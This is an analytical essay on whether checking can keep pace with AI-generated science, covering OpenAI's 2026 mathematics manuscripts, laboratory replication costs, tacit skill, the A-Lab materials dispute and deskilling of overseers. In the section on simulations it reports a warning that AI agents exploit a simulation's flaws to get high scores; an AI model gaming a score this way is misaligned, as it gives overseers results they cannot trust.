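On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign had broken the reasoning in one, and the other two depended on a construction that failed for the same reason, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions or update a citation. OpenAI said it would keep the earlier versions public, which would let outsiders see what went wrong.

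Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, and 17 (2.4%) had changes of any kind. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody knows how many manuscripts people had checked closely. If readers had checked only 50, for example, about a third of those would have needed changes. Readers also chose what to check, probably starting with famous problems and their own specialities, so what they found may not be typical of the rest.

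The early count mostly includes errors that are easy to find. Lee calls the sign error elementary, and a specialist can spot one like it in an afternoon. A gap in a 100-page argument may take months to find, and mathematicians did not repair the mistake about quasithin groups in the classification of finite simple groups for two decades.

We also can't learn much from the withdrawals about how much Lean helps. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as Zvi (2026) points out in *New Math from OpenAI*, but a single error caused all three withdrawals, so they count as one case. More than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean proof, so an error placed at random would probably have been in one of those anyway.

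OpenAI hasn't said which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, which matters for estimating the error rate. Even a careful screen can pass many errors when it has to sort through thousands of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 300 of the problems and wrote a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If the company's screening let through only 2% of the wrong proofs, it would publish 74 of them alongside the 300 correct ones, and about one published result in five would be wrong. Lean would catch most such mistakes in the formalised part. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. He expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

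First Proof can't supply the rate of serious errors in the unformalised manuscripts either, because its referees graded other systems on other problems, and no company chose which answers to submit. Mathematicians could estimate the rate directly by properly refereeing a random sample of, say, 60 of the manuscripts. If all 60 held up, probably fewer than 5% of the rest would contain serious errors. If ten failed, readers would know to distrust any unformalised result until someone had checked it.

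### The claims of 26 October

OpenAI tried three ways of publishing in its next release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. It simply posted the first result, a proof that a conjecture about how waves spread holds in every dimension. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had previously settled the Kakeya conjecture only in up to three dimensions.

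The second result is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that no algorithm can solve certain logic problems in less than exponential time, and hundreds of computer science papers assume it. OpenAI posted the model's output and asked experts, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis, to write explanations of that output. Those scientists know the problem as well as anyone and have good reason to look hard for a mistake.

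OpenAI withheld the third result. Its model had produced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous and consistent foundation. Proving this is the first part of another Millennium Prize problem. The second part, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

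The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that its members had checked that the formal statement, contained in about a million lines of Lean code, matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They published the code but withheld the 1,147-page proof until later in November, when they released it in response to what they called "a good deal of controversy".

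The committee's check did not settle how significant the theorem is. Edward Witten, who helped write the official version of the prize problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". Peter Woit, a Columbia mathematician and a persistent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the claim to have solved half of the prize problem is untrue.

Woit is harsher about the supplementary material, which OpenAI described as containing a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. He objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. He accepts that a Lean proof of something new and important in mathematics is a sign that the paper contains something worthwhile, but he sees no such sign for claims about physics. He took only a quick look at the new documents, but he could not have made these objections without them.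 For a month, outsiders could read only OpenAI's description of the result, not the argument for it.

### Where checking stood in late November

The counts of three withdrawals and 14 revisions date from the first days after the release, so they don't show what readers found later. In late November nobody had yet verified the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

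Olga Holtz of Berkeley distinguishes between results that have been claimed, results that others have independently verified, and results that mathematicians have understood and absorbed. Bañuelos puts most of the October release in the first group. There seems to be no public count of the manuscripts that outside mathematicians have confirmed. OpenAI's own formalisations can't replace such a count, because outsiders still have to check that each formal statement matches its paper.

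Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified much faster. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library announced "full confidence" in it. A self-described physics graduate student insisted that the code didn't prove the hypothesis, and her claim spread widely online, but the experts did not change their view. The Lean community accepted 17 million lines of code in a day, while the verdict on a proof in ordinary prose took more than seven weeks. This is the year's best evidence for the optimists, who think science can rely on checks no person performs. The Yang–Mills dispute limits what they can claim, because the physicists in it disagree about what the result means, and more Lean code won't settle that.

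Events in 2026 also gave some support to the idea that results should be built to be checkable. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have taken the company little effort and shown readers where to start. A record of dependencies helps readers trace faults like the sign error that invalidated two other papers. First Proof's scoring gave systems a reason not to submit weak proofs, and one system did withhold some. The idea is promising but mostly untested, because nobody compared how quickly or accurately people checked the same result in different formats.

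The pessimists were right that results would arrive faster than people could read them. Whether that becomes a lasting loss depends partly on how much work it would take to clear the backlog. One case gives a rough idea. Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found in September. Kogler then saw that OpenAI had published a proof of the same conjecture in its October release. He posted his own paper four hours later and says it is much better than OpenAI's.

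If each of the 372 families needed the same 20 days of work, the total would be about 7,400 days, or less than a day for each of the more than 8,000 people who had signed the Fields medallists' declaration. But only a few specialists can read any one paper, and many of the October papers are probably harder than Kogler's. Still, mathematicians could work through this release within a few years if universities and journals gave them credit for it. Kogler's experience shows why a young researcher might hesitate. He and his colleague did ten days of careful work, and OpenAI still published first.

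## Whether replication can keep pace with AI output

A mathematician can finish checking a proof sooner by working faster, but a scientist replicating an experiment also has to wait for cells to grow or a furnace to cool, and somebody has to pay for the materials. AI has made experimental claims much easier to propose, but so far it has done little to shorten these waits.

### Why the laboratory sets the pace

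In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) collected recipes for crystalline oxides from human chemists and a language model, then tried them in the laboratory. One of the human recipes takes about 30 hours: it heats a mixture of powders to 900 °C at 100 °C an hour, holds it there for 12 hours and cools it at the same rate. An impure product needs a second firing. The model also wrote a recipe that worked for this material, but writing recipes faster doesn't shorten the firing time.

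Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, write that staged testing of a new drug molecule can take a decade. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one drug to market, and report that the cost of developing an approved drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years. AI could make trials harder to run if it finds treatments that suit narrower groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

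Researchers can avoid some experiments by using data they already have. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug recover more often, but the records alone can't show whether the drug helped or doctors gave it to healthier patients. Simulations let researchers change one thing and see what follows, but they simplify reality. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting a simulation's flaws to get a high score, and recommend using both methods to decide which experiments to run rather than to replace them.

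Testing can become cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so claims that sequencing can settle are now much cheaper to check. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect progress to be uneven across fields.

### What it took to repeat 50 cancer experiments

The best record of what replication takes in a laboratory science comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The team set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Plans for 87 experiments passed peer review, and laboratories started 76 and completed 50 (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*).

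Many of the problems arose before the lab work began. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no help or didn't reply. The team couldn't get any data for 68% of the experiments. In one case the original authors agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but after more than a year the institutions still hadn't settled the legal agreement for sending it, so the team made the plasmid from scratch.

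The cells and animals then behaved unexpectedly, and two-thirds of the experiments the team started needed changes to the approved plan. The team could make every change in only 41% of those cases. One experiment required a particular gene to be active in at least 80% of a batch of brain tumour cells before the cells went into mice. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but it never reached 80% and gave up as costs rose, without having tested the original claim.

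On average a replication took 197 weeks, or nearly four years, from choosing the paper to having the results accepted for publication. The team had budgeted $25,000 per paper and spent $52,574, according to an appendix to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. Those figures leave out the project's own staff. The total of $1.52 million paid for 50 completed experiments, which is about $30,000 each. (The main text gives roughly $53,000 per experiment, but that is the total divided by 29 papers.)

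AI could help with much of this. The average replication took 197 weeks, of which 90 were laboratory work. The rest went on designing the experiments, preparing for them, writing them up and two rounds of peer review. If AI reduced the time for everything outside the laboratory to zero, the average replication would still take 90 weeks, a little more than twice as fast. Better records might also shorten the laboratory work, since some of it was troubleshooting.

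Laboratories can run many slow replications in parallel. With enough money, a field could repeat 1,000 experiments at once, though the results would still take years.

Results from preclinical cancer biology suggest that replication is worth doing. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reported that 46% of 112 effects met at least three of five yes-or-no criteria for replication. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller.

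### How many AI proposals anyone has tested

The largest known gap between the number of AI proposals and the number tested is probably in materials science. The usual example is GNoME, a DeepMind model that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that other researchers had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000, by the time DeepMind published the predictions. Even if all 736 were among the 380,000 structures that DeepMind considered most promising, that would be only about one in 500. The count dates from 2023 and will have risen since, but Bassen and colleagues still say that predictions outnumber syntheses by orders of magnitude.

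Prediction is also cheap. Helix, a Northwestern University science magazine, reports that a 2024 screening project led from the Toyota Research Institute used about $2.50 of electricity for each compound it identified. That figure excludes the cost of the computers and of making the compounds.

A failed attempt to make a predicted material is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, so a fair test may take several tries. When Bassen and colleagues tried to make materials that other laboratories had already made, the human recipes worked 83% of the time in the first round and the model's worked 75% of the time. Roughly one attempt in five failed, even though the materials were known to exist. Two runs of the same recipe sometimes gave different results. For materials nobody had reported, 17% of attempts with human recipes and 22% with the model's gave evidence of something new, though not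 always the intended material.

### How quickly a backlog grows

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 results a year and independently checks 100 of them. With AI, its output doubles every year, while its checking grows by 10% a year, which would be generous for most research budgets.

| Year | New results | Checks | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 110 | 5.5% |
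| 2 | 4,000 | 121 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 133 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 16,000 | 146 | 0.9% |

The field does more checking every year but still falls behind, and by the end of year 4 it has published 31,000 results and checked about 610. A single improvement in checking would help only temporarily. If a new instrument allowed ten times as many checks in year 4, the share of that year's results that are checked would go back up to about 9%, but four years later it would be below 1% again. To keep the share at 10%, the number of checks would have to double every year, as the number of results does.

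These numbers are invented, and no field's output can keep doubling for long. Mo's estimate that the real gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years also comes from repeated doubling, between 8 and 15 times. It is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. The length that agents could manage had been doubling every seven months, and more recently every four, which gives about eight and a half doublings in five years at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one.

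Those doublings don't mean that the number of results doubles at the same rate. An agent that can finish an eight-hour task instead of a four-hour one doesn't write twice as many papers, and may write the same number but make them more ambitious. The number of results also depends on how many agents people run and what they ask for. OpenAI's October release was so large partly because the company chose to pose about 4,000 problems.

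Mo also assumes that checking stays constant, but this matters less than it seems. If checking grew by 10% a year, it would be 1.6 times as large after five years, and the top of Mo's range would fall only from about 33,000 to 20,000. The assumption would matter a great deal if AI made checking grow nearly as fast as output, as it may already be doing for formal proofs. The invented field in the table would have about 20 times as many results per check after five years, which is a serious problem but far smaller than even the bottom of Mo's range.

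### Which results need checking

Optimists can reply that most of those 16,000 results don't need to be checked. A wrong prediction about a crystal does little harm if nobody uses the crystal, and anyone who wants to use it will have to make it first. Errington and colleagues similarly argue that only a small part of the literature has much influence on later research and investment, so a modest amount of replication could do a lot of good if it focused on that part. If other people relied on only 1% of the results in year 4, the field would have 160 results to check and the capacity to check 146.

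AI may also reduce the number of tests needed for each discovery. Google DeepMind reports that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked its Co-Scientist tool how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the one his team had spent most of a decade working out but hadn't published. A laboratory with such a list would still have to do the experiments, but it could start with the right one. This is a single success that the company chose to publicise, so it doesn't show how often the top suggestion is correct.

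The optimists' reply is sound but limited, because people often learn which results matter only after relying on them. The cancer project chose its papers partly by how often other scientists had cited them, and it finished eight to ten years after the papers were published. A better time to check is just before someone makes an expensive commitment. Errington and colleagues recount that an institute studying the nerve disease ALS tested more than 100 potential drugs in a type of mouse in which earlier studies had found benefits, and saw no benefit from any of them. Eight of those drugs also failed in clinical trials that cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of people. A replication costing tens of thousands of dollars would have been much cheaper than those trials.

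Some failed replications are acceptable in early-stage research. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research on cancer to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical trials. They are concerned that it selects so many findings that don't hold up, but they also want to know how it handles real effects, because stricter selection could discard treatments that work.

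### What a random audit can establish

Checking the influential results reveals little about the rest. To estimate how many of all its results are wrong, a field can check a small random sample. Suppose auditors pick 100 results at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. If 3% of the field's results were wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

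Statisticians use the rule of three, which says that when a random sample of n results contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by n. This limit hardly depends on the size of the field, so even in year 4 the field in the table has the capacity to audit 100 results.

The rule has conditions that are hard to meet in a laboratory science:

- The auditors have to draw the sample from a complete list, without letting authors or companies choose what goes in.
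- They have to finish the checks. The cancer project completed 26% of its planned experiments. If an audit of 100 results completed only 26 and all of them held up, the limit would be 11% instead of 3%, and it would apply only to the kind of result that auditors can manage to check.
- The checks have to catch the errors. If they miss half, a limit of 3% really means 6%.
- The results have to come from the same source as the ones people want to know about. An audit of last year's AI system doesn't cover its replacement.

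That last condition is hard to meet when checks are slow. At the cancer project's prices, an audit of 100 papers would cost about $5.3 million, which a large funder could afford. But if each replication took four years, an audit of papers from year 0 would be finished in year 4, when the field would be using different AI systems and publishing 16 times as much.

The rule also applies only if the auditors find no errors, and judging by the cancer results, they would find many. They could still estimate the error rate from the share of the sample that failed.

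Even a perfect audit can't show that any particular result is correct. If 3% of 16,000 results were wrong, the audit wouldn't identify which 480 they were. A doctor who wants to use one finding needs a check of that finding. Mo's proposal allows for this by combining automatic checks on everything with human review of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims.

### Whether automated laboratories close the gap

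*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) calls autonomous laboratories a scalable way to test what AI proposes, with each result helping to improve the next prediction. But Bassen and colleagues write that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate at which people discover and make materials. Both could be right, since the first claim is about the laboratories' potential rather than their record so far.

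On the available figures, replication is far from keeping pace with AI output. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, according to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*, though other chemists dispute the result. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt each of GNoME's 380,000 best candidates once. A hundred laboratories could do it in three years, which would be expensive but not unreasonable, though someone could generate another few million candidates in that time.

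Governments have started to pay for more capacity. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories. At the cancer project's average cost per paper, that would have paid for replications of about 1,900 papers. Automation won't speed up every kind of test, though, since it doesn't increase the number of volunteers for drug trials.

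Faster laboratories also produce more results that need checking. When a robot makes a material that an AI system has proposed, that work is usually part of the original result, and a replication would require another laboratory to make the material again. If scientists use all the new machine time for discoveries, automation will lengthen the backlog of unreplicated results.

Automated laboratories could keep replication from falling behind by reserving a fixed share of experimental time for repeating other laboratories' work. If every tenth run were a replication, the ratio of replications to new experiments would stay the same however fast the machines became. Errington and colleagues mention a precedent in DARPA's Friend or Foe programme, which spends part of its budget on independent verification. This approach would work best where tests are short and standardised, as in some of materials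 science, and it would not help check the millions of predictions that never reach a laboratory.

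## Tacit skill, the experimenter's regress and automated laboratories

An automated laboratory can repeat another laboratory's experiment only if someone has first turned the experiment into instructions. Written instructions have always left out some of the skill that experiments need. Chemists who use robots have to write down more of that skill, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment worked. A long dispute about a robotic laboratory in California centred on that judgement.

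### Skill that instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists keep their balance by steering into each wobble, but few could state this rule, and reading it wouldn't teach anyone to ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi recalled watching a new, imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary. It went a year without producing a flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

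The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he followed laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, which sends an electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970, and other physicists could read descriptions of it. By Collins's account, nobody got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who hadn't was not enough. The length of the wires between the capacitors and the electrodes mattered, for example, but a circuit diagram doesn't show it.

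People with the skill may not know which parts of it matter. Collins later studied a Russian measurement of how well a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western groups took about 20 years to repeat it, and a group in Glasgow managed it only after working alongside the Russians. The Russians passed on some habits that nobody had thought to write down.

Collins looked at a few laboratories working on new and difficult devices, so his studies don't show that adequate instructions are impossible. Companies later sold TEA lasers to people who had never met a builder, although someone with the skill first had to build that skill into the product.

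AI models can now answer a beginner's questions at the bench, which a printed protocol can't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either language models or the internet only. About 5% of those with language models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the core workflow, a difference that chance could easily explain. Newer models might help novices more.

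### The experimenter's regress

Experimenters can at least tell when a TEA laser works, because its beam can burn through solid material. They have a harder problem when they don't know what a working instrument should detect. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress, and his main example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts.

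In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that he had detected them. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars with sensors that picked up tiny vibrations, and two bars about 1,000 km apart had repeatedly responded at the same moment. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber objected that their detectors weren't equivalent to his, and the argument could then go round in a circle:

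1. To find out whether waves as strong as Weber's were reaching Earth, physicists needed a good detector.
2. A good detector was one that gave the right result.
3. The right result was a signal if such waves were arriving, and no signal if they weren't.
4. To find out which, physicists needed a good detector.

Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by the mid-1970s. Collins argued that the experiments alone couldn't have forced them to, and that physicists also relied on judgements about who was competent and which arguments deserved attention.

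Experimenters can try to escape the regress by calibrating an instrument, which means testing it on a signal of known size. Weber's critics fed electrical pulses into the bars and found that their method of processing the data detected the pulses better than his did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Calibrating with the pulses therefore meant assuming that they resembled waves nobody had yet detected.

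In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argued against Collins that the critics had several independent reasons for rejecting Weber's result. They had run Weber's preferred method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also reported simultaneous responses in his detector and another group's, but because of a time-zone error, the matching records came from about four hours apart. No wave could have caused those coincidences, so Weber's analysis could evidently produce false signals.

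Franklin's argument is stronger, because the time-zone error counts against Weber's analysis whether or not gravitational waves exist. Collins is right that people still had to decide how much weight to give each argument, and Weber never accepted their conclusion. But they could decide well only because the groups had exchanged data and several of them knew how such detectors go wrong.

### What an exact copy can repeat

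A robot's protocol is a file that a second laboratory can also run. This removes one common source of failed replication, the incomplete written descriptions that delayed the cancer project.

Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024), in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, tested the idea with a language called χDL. Describing a reaction takes about 50 lines, which software at each site translates into commands for the local robot. Teams in Vancouver and Glasgow exchanged files. For one compound, Glasgow ran Vancouver's procedure unchanged and got the same 59% yield on the first attempt. The Glasgow chemists could also see in the file exactly how Vancouver had dried the product, a step that a written protocol would usually cover in one vague phrase. They saw that this method wasted material and changed the equipment. The yield rose to 71%, and Vancouver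 got 72% with the new version.

Another synthesis transferred less well. The Vancouver laboratory made an intermediate with a 45% yield and converted it to the final product with an 82% yield, while the Glasgow yields were 88% and 47%. The overall yields were close, at 37% and 41%, but the yields for each step differed by nearly a factor of two. Rauschen and colleagues attribute this to crystallisation, which was done partly by hand in Vancouver and automated in Glasgow. A chemist who reads "dissolve in a minimal amount of solvent" adds a little at a time and watches the flask, but the program needed a fixed volume, and too much solvent lowers the yield.

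More recent evidence comes from cloud laboratories, where researchers program robots remotely. In *Cross-laboratory validation of machine learning models for copper nanocluster synthesis*, Montoya-Gonzalez, González-Huerta and colleagues (2025) made tiny clusters of copper atoms and measured how much light the samples absorbed. Absorption by the successful samples varied by 10–20% across four batches. The researchers then repeated one of their 40 recipes at a second site, in Pittsburgh rather than Austin. The absorption peak was at the same wavelength, which suggests that the clusters had formed again. But they give the variation in the peak's intensity only as "below 50%", and suspect that the age of the stock solutions affected it.

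Montoya-Gonzalez and colleagues also report no significant differences between the two sites. That is a weak standard, because a noisy comparison can easily miss a real difference. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that laboratories decide beforehand how large a difference they will tolerate, then require the whole confidence interval to fall inside that margin. If the margin is 5 percentage points of yield, a measured difference of 1 point would pass with an interval from −2 to 4 but fail with an interval from −9 to 11, although neither result would be statistically significant. Under the proposed test, laboratories also record local calibration and the work that operators do, since either could explain why a result did or didn't transfer.

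Automated laboratories have worked together on a larger scale. *LAP* (2026) describes a single search for laser materials that involved five sites in Canada, Scotland, the United States and Japan and produced more than 1,000 candidates. The search shows that the sites can share a project, but not how closely their results would agree if they all made the same material.

Close agreement can also be misleading. Austin and Pittsburgh used the same models of robot and spectrometer with the same software, so a design fault in the spectrometer would have affected both. Repeating an experiment on identical equipment tests whether the first result was an accident of one run or one site, but detecting a fault shared by all the equipment requires measuring the sample in a different way. Likewise, if software that identifies materials confuses one crystal with another, a hundred laboratories running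 it can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

### The A-Lab dispute

In November 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, described 41 compounds it made in 17 days as new. The magazine Chemistry World reported that the lab ran 21 experiments a day. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. The team chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published syntheses proposed recipes, and robots weighed, mixed and heated the powders. Software then identified the products, and if the target made up less than half of a sample, another program suggested a new recipe.

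The software relied on X-ray diffraction. When X-rays hit a powdered crystal, the regular layers of atoms scatter them strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, a program starts from a proposed structure, calculates the pattern it would produce, and adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This shows how well one structure fits, but another might fit just as well.

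Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the A-Lab results on social media soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others to examine every claimed product. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of which were made with human help.

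| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem arose because the calculations behind A-Lab's targets could represent only ordered crystals, in which magnesium and nickel atoms, for example, each have their own places. In a disordered crystal, these atoms share the same places at random. An ordered version of a known disordered material therefore looked like a new compound.

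One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have produced an extra peak at about 21° if its atoms were ordered, but the peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms also matched an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide should therefore measure about 4.203, which matches the A-Lab structure file.

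Another target contained tin, antimony and lead, and X-rays could hardly have distinguished it from a known compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the predicted compound and the known one have nearly identical patterns.

Leeman and colleagues had to recover the original measurements from the published graphs, so they don't call their own identifications definitive. Their main objection is that the A-Lab team looked for evidence that the target was present without also asking whether known materials could explain the same pattern.

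Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what a person could do outside it. That is a fair defence of the robotics, but it doesn't establish which materials the laboratory made.

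Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (January 2026) explain in the formal correction, *Author Correction*, that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand and confirmed 36, with four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. The corrected paper therefore claims 36 of 57 targets. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports a 12% rate of misattribution, but the correction lists four of 40 identifications, or 10%, as inconclusive, and those may still be right.

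The two sides disagree less than it may seem. In the corrected paper, a synthesis is successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so many products that the critics rejected as already known can still be successes. The critics were largely right about novelty. The A-Lab team still maintains that each of its 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is present, a claim the critics had disputed for many of the products.

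The dispute resembled Collins's regress. A-Lab's identification software provided the evidence that the lab had made its targets, but the only sign that the software worked was that it had found them. The critics avoided this circular reasoning much as Franklin described, using a missing peak, the spacing of the atoms and what chemists already knew about the ingredients.

The missing judgement is clearest in that last kind of evidence. One sample, supposedly KMn₃O₆, had been heated to 1,000 °C. Chemists already knew that a similar potassium–manganese oxide forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C, so the sample could easily have been that oxide instead. Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that many of the products had identical patterns, which should have suggested that they were variants of one material.

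People wrote and refereed the A-Lab paper, but that wasn't enough to catch its errors. Someone with the right experience had to look at the individual patterns and doubt them. The robots took 17 days to run the experiments, and the correction appeared almost 26 months after the paper.

### Where people are still needed

Automation is good at recording what a laboratory did. The cloud laboratory in Austin logs the speed and angle of each pipette, the humidity of the room and the actual amounts dispensed. It also keeps video. If such a log had existed for the TEA laser, it might have included the length of the wires, even though nobody knew the length mattered. Robots can also record failed syntheses, which chemists seldom publish.

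Sensors can replace some judgements that chemists used to make by eye. In Vancouver, a program took a sample from a reaction every ten minutes and ended the reaction when the amount of unreacted ingredient had almost stopped changing. A similar program could eventually add solvent until a solid just dissolves.

Setting up the machines still takes a lot of human work. According to *LAP*, the A-Lab's control software handles 28 devices of 16 types, and each needs a connection that somebody has coded by hand. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) also notes that laboratories need substantial engineering beyond automating written protocols. The engineers who do this work probably acquire tacit knowledge, such as which gripper slips and which furnace runs hot. Manual work also produced two more of the A-Lab's targets, when researchers reground some of the failed samples and heated them to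 higher temperatures.

Software for identifying materials has improved since 2023. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that searches all plausible combinations of known structures, tests each against the diffraction pattern and returns several explanations when more than one fits. A person then chooses between them or orders another kind of measurement. The A-Lab analysis had omitted this check for other explanations. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) deals with a different fault, in which the program fails to recognise a structure because small errors in its database entry shift its peaks.

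Testing such programs on known samples is a form of calibration, so Weber's objection to calibration applies here too. *MatDiffract* (2026) tests its software on 875 experimental patterns from a curated set of samples, each containing a single material. A robotic furnace often produces mixtures that include leftover ingredients, so a program could do well on the curated set and badly on the furnace's products. A more demanding test would hide known mixtures and disordered crystals among a laboratory's real samples and count how often the software mistook one for a new compound.

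Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no system had yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help. They want laboratories to prioritize validating automated measurements, because the A-Lab correction showed that such measurements can be wrong in ways a person would notice. Whether a person notices depends on their experience. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that people who use self-driving laboratories need hands-on experience even more than before, because they must develop an intuition for how experiments go wrong. A chemist who has only sent files to a robot would have had few chances to learn what a bad diffraction fit looks like.

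## Whether scientists lose the skill to check

Engineers automated chemical plants and cockpits decades before anyone automated a laboratory, and the people they left in charge got less practice at a harder job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that designers automate whatever they can, then leave operators to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. A fault usually calls for unusual actions, so operators need more skill then than in normal running, but their skills have weakened over months of watching. Bainbridge writes that the knowledge they need "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that people who get it only from classroom teaching won't understand or remember much of it.

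Bainbridge also thought that checking a machine that makes better decisions than its operators was "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because people can't make the decisions well enough, then asks people to confirm its decisions. Those people can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A scientist who has to approve every step of an AI system's work could likewise approve steps without paying attention to them.

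Scientists have more time to make up for lost skills than control-room operators, who may have only seconds to react. A mathematician who doubts a lemma can spend weeks checking it and relearning what she has forgotten. But she has to doubt it first, and that probably depends on having done similar work herself.

### Lost skills and skills nobody acquired

Deskilling is losing an ability by handing the task to a tool. Never-skilling is failing to acquire an ability because a tool did the task during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds mis-skilling, in which people learn an AI system's mistakes as if they were facts.

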